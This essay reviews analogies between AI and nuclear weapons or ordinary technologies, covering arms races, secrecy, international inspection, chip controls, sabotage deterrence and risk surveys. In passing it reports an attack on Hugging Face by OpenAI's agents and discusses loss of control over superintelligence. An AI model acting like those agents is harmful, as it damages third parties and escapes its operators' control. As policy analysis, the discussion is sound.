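Most of the scholars in Hatz's review don't regard the overall competition over AI as an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, but they accept that an arms race in military AI is possible. One model she describes, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, combines the fear that drives an arms race with features of a patent race, such as the advantage of being first. It suggests that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and that investment in safety can increase the danger, since a government that feels safer may deploy an immature system sooner.

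Hendrycks and colleagues raise what seems to me the most damaging objection to a Manhattan Project for AI. Germany and Japan never learned enough about the original project to interfere with it, but an AI project in the American desert would be visible to satellites, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. China would not wait to find out whether the United States was about to dominate it or lose control of the AI. A defender of the project could reply that superintelligence might bring a more lasting advantage than the bomb, since the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But a more lasting advantage would also give China more reason to stop the United States from gaining it.

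### Keeping it secret

Leo Szilard worried about the bomb before anybody knew how to make one. In 1933 he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and he soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Early in 1939, after German chemists had discovered fission, he asked physicists in America and France to hold back results that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and within weeks two other German chemists had alerted their country's war office.

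American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project then supplied much of the design.

According to Hatz, Katja Grace's case study of Szilard finds that his campaign had at best limited or ambiguous success, though it probably helped later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, the key ideas behind a very powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. This, he argues, would leave little time for people who plan to do most safety work just before somebody builds such an AI, relying on secrecy to preserve a lead.

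His evidence is one project with an unusual group of spies, several of whom believed in communism, so AI companies might leak more or less. But theft would probably do more damage with AI. The Soviet Union had the American design, yet it still had to build reactors and plutonium plants, and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

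Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that secrecy also does political harm by damaging decision-making inside organisations and the trust that cooperation depends on. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published in December 2026, argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence and responsibility scientists have. Szilard's career only partly supports this. He had some influence while physicists could still decide what to publish. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking for restraint in the use of the bomb, but it did not reach the president before Hiroshima.

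### The Baruch Plan

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, advised President Truman to approach the Soviet Union about sharing control of the bomb. Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a scheme in a report to the government the following March, and Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

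Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, find it striking that governments considered the plan at all. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb made governments willing to listen to proposals that would normally have seemed naive. In 2024 Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revived the idea of international control, this time for AI, arguing that new technologies may call for measures on the same scale.

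Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think an AI scheme that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals.

This is sensible advice, but the history can't show that a fairer plan would have worked. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and might have refused any terms that required him to stop. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that this is only one case.

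Boudreaux and colleagues also compare the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from others. If the same condition applies to AI, an agreement will have to wait until the United States and China both feel endangered. That could be too late for misaligned AI, because both countries would already have built the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

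### Inspectors for AI

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Its inspectors do this partly by comparing a country's records with what is actually in its stores, using thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

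In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed something similar for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, test them against safety standards and limit their deployment. The following month António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as an example.

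The idea of an IAEA for AI comes up often in the works that Hatz reviewed, and most of those that analyse it stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble with enforcement. Iraq hid a weapons programme from it before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. AI also changes much faster than international bodies do. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, whereas nothing like ChatGPT existed twelve years before OpenAI made its proposal.

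A less discussed problem is that IAEA inspections are compulsory mainly for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear states, including the United States and China, accept inspections only voluntarily and on their own terms. An AI agency would have to inspect those two countries because they lead the field, so it would need a power over them that the IAEA has never had. The closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors kept permanent watch outside a missile plant in each other's country.

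### Chips in the place of uranium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. It helps that bomb material is difficult to make. A country needs plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of noticing them.

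Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence recording every chip, its buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, sealed cameras would show that the declared chips were still there, and officials would supervise the disposal of old ones. Unlike uranium, a chip could also check its own location and lock if somebody tampered with it. The proposal is based on the finding that computing power is the best predictor of what an AI model can do, with a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power behind a model and its benchmark results.

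Even critics of the comparison accept that both technologies rely on scarce physical inputs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, call this the "one fortunate similarity" between them, and write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But they think the similarity ends there. Power stations don't need bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can watch for enrichment to that level. An AI system that designs medicines, by contrast, could also help to design a nerve agent.

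Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, writing for AI Frontiers, add that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes the country's position in the world. The value of AI is a matter of degree, so there is no single step for a treaty to forbid.

The comparison is weakest once training has finished. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a developer can train a model once and copy it any number of times. If a company publishes the weights, no government can recall them. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a limit on chips that blocks a dangerous model one year may permit it a few years later. The 95% correlation shows that bigger models have done better, but it doesn't show that a given capability will always need the same number of chips.

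Some proposals also copy the treaty's bargain. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would have leading countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that stay out. But technology shared for peaceful purposes can be put to military use, as when India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied.

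Mauricio Baker makes the best case that compliance with AI treaties could be checked. In his 2023 study of nuclear arms control, as Hatz reports it, he argues that the difficulties could shrink to a level nuclear negotiators have already handled. Inspectors would focus on hardware, which they can find and count, rather than try to judge software. Hatz's other sources point out that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation that could reveal them, but that a large data centre needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity.

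Baker's argument depends on governments developing the methods and institutions before they need them. It also applies better to the training of very large new models than to models that people have already downloaded. So it answers the claim that nobody could detect cheating on a limit to new training, but it doesn't solve the problem of copying.

### Deterrence by sabotage

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had missiles in underground silos and on submarines that would survive a surprise attack. Whoever struck first would be destroyed in return, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. To preserve it, the two countries agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles.

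Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is approaching a similar stalemate, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to build a superintelligence on its own, it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project. They could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training process, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Because each government knows that others can do this, it should be deterred from seeking dominance.

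Defence would be difficult, they argue. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. To stop the standoff from turning into war, they want governments to:

- make clear which actions would provoke which response;
- put large data centres far from cities;
- agree not to fortify them;
- let rivals inspect projects, so that ordinary AI services don't become targets.

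They don't expect the stalemate to last for decades, and hope that it would give governments an incentive to accept verification in the meantime.

Nuclear deterrence was stable because a country that launched first could not escape retaliation, so it had nothing to gain. The analogy fails here because a country that sabotages a rival's AI project early enough removes the threat. The fear of being second, which survivable missiles were meant to reduce, would return. It would also be hard to tell when a project had gone too far, because progress in AI has no equivalent of the first test explosion, which other countries can detect.

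History gives little support to the claim that rivals will act by default to stop each other's programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949, while it alone had the bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target country could strike back with nuclear weapons. Governments have so far preferred to accept an opponent's progress when it could strike back that way.

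A supporter could answer that cyberattacks offer less drastic options than presidents had in 1949, and that a superintelligence would threaten rivals more than a few early bombs did. That is plausible, and countries seem likely to spy on and interfere with rival projects. But covert sabotage usually only delays a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran went on to install many more.

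### The general objections

Four differences between AI and the atomic bomb come up repeatedly: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, people can copy it as software, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Allison recommends nuclear history as a guide but thinks such differences matter more than the similarities. Each difference weakens some nuclear precedents more than others.

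Private ownership of AI is a problem especially for a new Manhattan Project. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to a count that Klyman and Piliero cite. Allison calls the idea of the American government taking over the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy". But the United States has long regulated private companies that run nuclear power stations, and most lessons in Hatz's fourth area, domestic safety, come from that experience. Under one proposal, AI developers would have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators must. Another draws on the special insurance and liability rules that governments created for nuclear accidents.

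These works are more optimistic than most of the others, perhaps too optimistic. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will suffer serious damage, and American regulators aim for less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for loss of control over an AI, so a developer could meet a numerical limit on paper by choosing convenient assumptions.

AI has so many uses that a ban would mean giving up many benefits, but this is less of a problem for rules about behaviour. Klyman and Piliero recommend such rules, citing a 1972 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but changed how their ships and aircraft operated near one another. They suggest that its requirement to announce dangerous manoeuvres could be adapted so that countries warn each other of AI accidents or the start of a very large training run.

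Several of the works that Hatz reviewed contrast the lack of agreement about AI's danger with the consensus about the bomb's danger after Hiroshima. This difference explains less than it seems to, because the consensus did not bring control. The Baruch Plan had failed within eighteen months of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades later, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers.

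### Pacing AI and the talks of 2026

By late 2026 many people were arguing about whether governments should slow development of the most capable AI. Gibbons, a specialist in nuclear politics, wants the American government to gain time to deal with AI's threats, and thinks the Manhattan Project framing pushes policy in the wrong direction. She prefers to compare AI with the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The heads of a few AI companies likewise decide alone whether to release systems that could eventually harm millions. Unlike with a launch order, any harm from a release would come later, through people who misuse the system. The comparison is still useful because it identifies a specific remedy, requiring someone else's consent before a release.

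Wang has become chief AI officer at Meta, and his recent writing warns about the industry as well as rival states. In a November essay, he wrote that people would probably need to depart from the "default path" to keep control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025, had dismissed a voluntary halt to AI development as unrealistic because armies want the capabilities that would trigger the halt.

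The AI talks between the United States and China are modelled more on the later Cold War than on 1945. The two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that Washington would learn more from such talks about China's progress and weaknesses. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

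*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official versions. The White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't limit the talks to machines far more capable than people. Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. The description of the channel as "nuclear-hotline-style" comes from the article's headline.

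The hotline label fits reasonably well. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the missile crisis, and used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both the hotline and the new arrangements between the United States and China as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since the new arrangements don't limit either country's AI or include any way to check compliance. It describes little appetite for more, especially after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February. It also reports that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring, which is one reason a hotline might be needed.

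An AI hotline between governments will be of little use for incidents caused by companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, unless companies have to report them quickly. A government can warn a rival only about incidents it has heard of. The nuclear hotline of 1963 did not have this weakness, because the governments at both ends controlled the weapons.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes one aim as "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Later that month Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement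 from their meeting included this. In 2024, by contrast, the two countries had put in writing that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Sharing safety technology would go further. The United States stood to benefit if the Soviet Union fitted its warheads with electronic locks, known as permissive action links, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Klyman and Piliero quote the former White House official Jason Matheny, who wants an equivalent for AI that a country would be glad to see its competitors use. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear cooperation, which Hatz reviews, suggests this will be hard. The more complex the technology, the more each side has to reveal to help the other, and the more trust it needs.

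A binding limit on AI looks unlikely. VOA reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, writes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for treaties on AI safety and for government measures to slow AI's progress, and that governments have largely ignored them. Trager co-wrote the 2024 proposal that revived the idea of international control, but in December 2026 he saw little hope that the United States and China would agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI, at least for now. He instead proposed an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance.

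## Printing presses, electricity and aircraft: comparisons with ordinary technologies

Many people who reject the bomb as a model for AI compare it instead with technologies that changed daily life without threatening human survival. When Senator Josh Hawley asked in 2023 whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, the press was the hopeful option. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley executives promote AI as the new electricity. Both comparisons put AI among general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy. These technologies spread over decades, and people learned to manage them along the way.

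### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal too. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", so they reject the starting point of the second species argument. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

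Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these into products. People then have to adopt the products, and often have to change their habits, organisations or laws to get much out of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Benefits and harms come from use, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects on society to take decades, even if AI itself improves quickly.

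The electrification of factories is the standard example of slow adoption. In a late nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* recounts that managers at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and reached about half only around 1920. The economist Tyler Cowen says that the United States needed 40 years to distribute electricity well, and in *Human life in a post-AGI world* he calls the idea that AI will remake everything within a year or two "very, very, very wrong".

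The printing press also spread slowly, carried from city to city by German craftsmen who rarely shared the technique with strangers, according to The Innovation Show. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) lists the press, the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution among upheavals that institutions eventually absorbed. He concludes that no past transition was a true singularity, meaning a break after which familiar laws and methods of government stop working. But institutions took a long time to absorb the press. Printed pamphlets inflamed more than a century of religious conflict, and printers sold many editions of a manual for hunting witches. A technology can be normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still do great harm before people learn to live with it.

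Enthusiasts answer that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, and often show a chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can give millions of people a new feature overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT added models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They also emphasize how slowly ChatGPT grew after its first two months. This point was weaker, because the service had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

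### Could AI do the adapting itself?

Engineers and managers had to work out new factory layouts to use electricity, which caused much of the delay. An AI that could do everything a person can do could also reorganise the firm that bought it. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. The blogger sees no task that AI cannot learn, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and then train a model on the recordings. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle, people could still work with their brains, and it is unclear what they would do if machines replaced those too.

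Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual early effects don't imply that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically correct, because someone who expects AI to transform the world suddenly in ten years also expects the years before that to look fairly ordinary. Slow effects today are therefore weak evidence for either side.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside AI systems. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious, and a more capable computer would not remove the institutional obstacles. They therefore doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, would lead to superintelligence. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely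 if AI achieves self-improvement. Narayanan repeated the condition at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, and says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. The history of electricity can't establish whether such a discontinuity will occur.

Narayanan and Kapoor's framework includes some testable predictions. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasts are easy to score once the event has happened, but persuasion is harder to score because researchers first have to agree on what a person's interests are.

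### Offices and hackers in 2026

Defenders of the framework can point to much of the economic evidence from 2026. The Indian Express reported in February that 80% of firms in a large National Bureau of Economic Research survey saw no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. Gallup found that 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI at the end of 2025, about the same share as three months earlier. One flat quarter is weak evidence of a plateau, but even Sam Altman called the pace "surprisingly slow".

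In software and AI research, by contrast, Narayanan accepts that capabilities are advancing very rapidly. He and Kapoor helped to test whether AI agents could take over such research, and published early results from two case studies in August. The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Skilled engineering was therefore not enough for good research at that point, though two cases are too few to show how long that will remain true.

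The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument, citing ordinary growth and American unemployment below 5%, but not the safety half. He points to AI's potential use in cyberattacks and biological weapons and thinks its unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), writing that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their argument about slow adoption in offices therefore doesn't apply to hackers.

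Events in the autumn made this concession look important. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects rapid change, described one day in October as probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity so far. He explains in *AI #191* that a leak had led to the announcement of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, a day before a repair was available. The following month, in *AI #195*, he reported another weekly rise in incidents, which organisations mostly blamed on overloaded systems or hurried repairs. These incidents support Thompson's claim that harm can outpace ordinary adaptation. But they provide little evidence about extinction, and the slow distribution of repairs is exactly what Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fix.

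### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan call their alternative resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a sceptical blog post, gives a formula that helps to explain the choice:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Restricting AI models is meant to reduce the hazard, while resilience reduces vulnerability to any attacker, whatever tools they use. For cyberattacks, resilience means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair their weak points. For biological weapons, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. Benthall, too, wants more money for public health institutions, because the direct cause of death from an engineered virus is the virus, whether or not AI helped to design it.

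Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computing. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Defenders also gained from freely available programs that find software flaws far faster than a person could unaided. They could run these programs on their own systems with better access than attackers had.

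They admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers brought down major commercial websites. They also think temporary restrictions on advanced models may help by giving defenders time. Because openly published models trail the best closed ones by only months, they expect any attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation to require ever stricter controls.

Resilience is a convincing answer to harms that people can recover from. On the early internet, a website that went down could be back the next day, so people could learn from failures. Extinction would leave no chance to learn this way, so policy has to prevent every fatal case in advance, which is closer to what Thompson wants. Makrehchi tries to combine the two views. He expects established methods to handle most uses of AI but wants independent audits, staged releases and the means to shut systems down for the extreme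 ones. One of his tests for telling these apart is whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight.

### Doomsday forecasts that failed

People who see AI as an ordinary technology often add that earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong. The best-known example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's claim in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions that decade, far fewer than he predicted. Farmers adopted high-yielding wheat and rice, birth rates fell, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did in 1968.

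Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a trend and ignore how people would respond. It is also a reason to trust a forecaster less if he has been wrong before. It counts less against warnings by other people with different arguments. A fair sample of past warnings would also include some that came true, such as those about the levees of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Some warnings look false afterwards because people heeded them. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the worst predictions of ozone loss did not come true.

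Promises about technology have a poor record too. According to The Indian Express, promoters said radio would bring "perpetual peace on earth" and television would end war. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls a technologist telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months. These failures should lower confidence in predictions of rapid change, whether wonderful or fatal.

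Extinction warnings have the further problem that undermined the list of false alarms in The American Conservative: nobody would be left to record one that came true. Suppose somebody has lived through three extinction warnings and wonders whether such warnings are mostly empty, each with a 1% chance of coming true, or serious, each with a 50% chance. The probability of surviving all three is

- 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97% if the warnings are mostly empty;
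- 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% if they are serious.

Survival favours neither view. Anyone able to ask the question must have survived, and if we take that as given, survival has a probability of 100% on both views. If we ignored this, survival would seem to favour the first view by nearly eight to one.

Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, and Teruji Thomas has argued that it does not show a bias in the historical record. One can reply that people were less likely to be alive in the dangerous world, so being alive is some evidence that the world is safe. Even if survival counts fully as evidence of safety, it covers only dangers that people have already faced. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. That is reassuring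 about asteroids and volcanoes, but people have no such record of living with machines more capable than themselves.

### The plane with a 14% chance of crashing

Aircraft are among the safest ordinary technologies, and campaigners compare AI with them to portray its development as reckless. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, asks whether you would join a test flight if aeroplane engineers thought there was a 14% chance of a crash. In PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, 14% is the chance that AI researchers "on average" give to superintelligence leading to very bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The page does not name a survey as the source of this figure.

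The number and most of the wording match a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2022. It was sent to more than 4,000 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 responded. In one question, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the last option was 14%, and the median was 5%.

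The mean is the total of the answers divided by the number of people, while the median is the middle answer. The two can be far apart. If ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 72%, to use invented numbers, the mean would be 14% and the median 5%, with more than half of the total coming from one person. Saying that "researchers on average believe there's a 14% chance" would be arithmetically correct, but many readers would take it to mean that a typical researcher said 14%, when a typical researcher said about 5%. Neither number is the only correct summary, since the mean gives full weight to a worried minority who may be right.

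The way the question is asked also affects the answers. People asked to divide 100% among listed options tend towards equal shares, here 20% each. The survey asked about machines that outperform workers, whereas PauseAI describes an AI "vastly more intelligent than humans". "Extremely bad" may also include outcomes other than extinction, and Benthall asks what could be as bad as extinction. When AI Impacts repeated the question in its larger 2023 survey, the median was still 5% but the mean fell to about 9%. A different question in that survey, about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a century, again gave a mean of about 14%.

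In an earlier version of the comparison, published in the *New York Times* in March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine that half of a plane's engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The figures came from a question about losing control of advanced AI in the 2022 survey. Only 162 people answered that question.

Aviation risks are usually frequencies. The airlines' trade association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million. Anyone can check such a rate against next year's flights. The 14% describes a single event, which can't be repeated to show whether the researchers judged it correctly. The researchers are experts in building AI, which doesn't make them experts in forecasting its effects on civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy" and,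 in *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, describe them as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

PauseAI's choice of a test flight partly meets this objection. A new aircraft has no accident record either, so its engineers must also rely on judgement, though they have tested its parts and flown similar designs. More importantly, before a large airliner enters service, regulators expect its manufacturer to show that a catastrophic failure of its systems is extremely improbable, by convention less than one in a billion per hour of flight. If the engineers' estimates ranged from 0 to 72%, regulators would not let the airline sell tickets, whatever the average. The comparison therefore works better as an argument about who has to prove safety than as an estimate of the risk.

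The aircraft comparison is less useful as a guide to what to do. A passenger loses little by taking another flight, but giving up advanced AI might mean losing medical treatments that would save many lives. A traveller escaping a war might reasonably board a plane with a 14% chance of crashing. However, unlike a nervous passenger, who can refuse to board, people who want no part in AI cannot opt out.

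Aviation also became safe partly because people learned from its disasters. After two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air in 1954, investigators repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it burst. They traced the failures to metal fatigue, and designers changed how they built aircraft. This kind of learning would be impossible after an extinction caused by AI, because no one would be left to investigate.

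### Nuclear power and golden rice

Opponents of strict AI rules also cite past technologies as warnings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that excessive precaution had held back civilian nuclear power, and he called this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. His argument has force because coal has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

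Genetically modified crops are a similar case. In 2000 scientists announced golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines approved the rice for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024. By then, a large review by the American National Academies had found no evidence that approved modified crops were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones.

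Regulation explains only part of the slow adoption of nuclear power and golden rice. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and construction was expensive. The first golden rice contained too little beta-carotene, the source of its vitamin A, to be of much use, and breeders needed years to improve it. Other genetically modified crops spread quickly, and farmers now grow them on nearly 200 million hectares.

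Nuclear power's safety record is also weak evidence that the rules were unnecessary, since the rules helped to produce it. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a dangerous design and lacked the containment building that Western regulators required. The comparison with nuclear power or rice also assumes that the worst accident is limited, and people who fear extinction by AI deny this. If they are wrong, strict rules will cause deaths and reduce wealth, possibly by a great deal, but governments can relax the rules later, as some have done for modified crops.

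Andreessen's example of nuclear power also gives AI companies a reason to want safety rules, because accidents did much to turn the public against it. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after Chernobyl, and by 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors, though none of them was of the Chernobyl type.

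## Studies of the comparison itself: the metaphors people use and the effect of changing them

People on both sides of the dispute over AI rules choose their comparisons expecting audiences to react differently to the atomic bomb than to the printing press. Such a difference would be a framing effect, a change in people's judgement caused by how an issue is presented. Researchers look for framing effects with survey experiments, giving randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers. The best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime.

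### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were identical. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The others preferred social reform, such as better schools. In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the two texts differed by a single word, and the shares suggesting enforcement were 71% and 54%.

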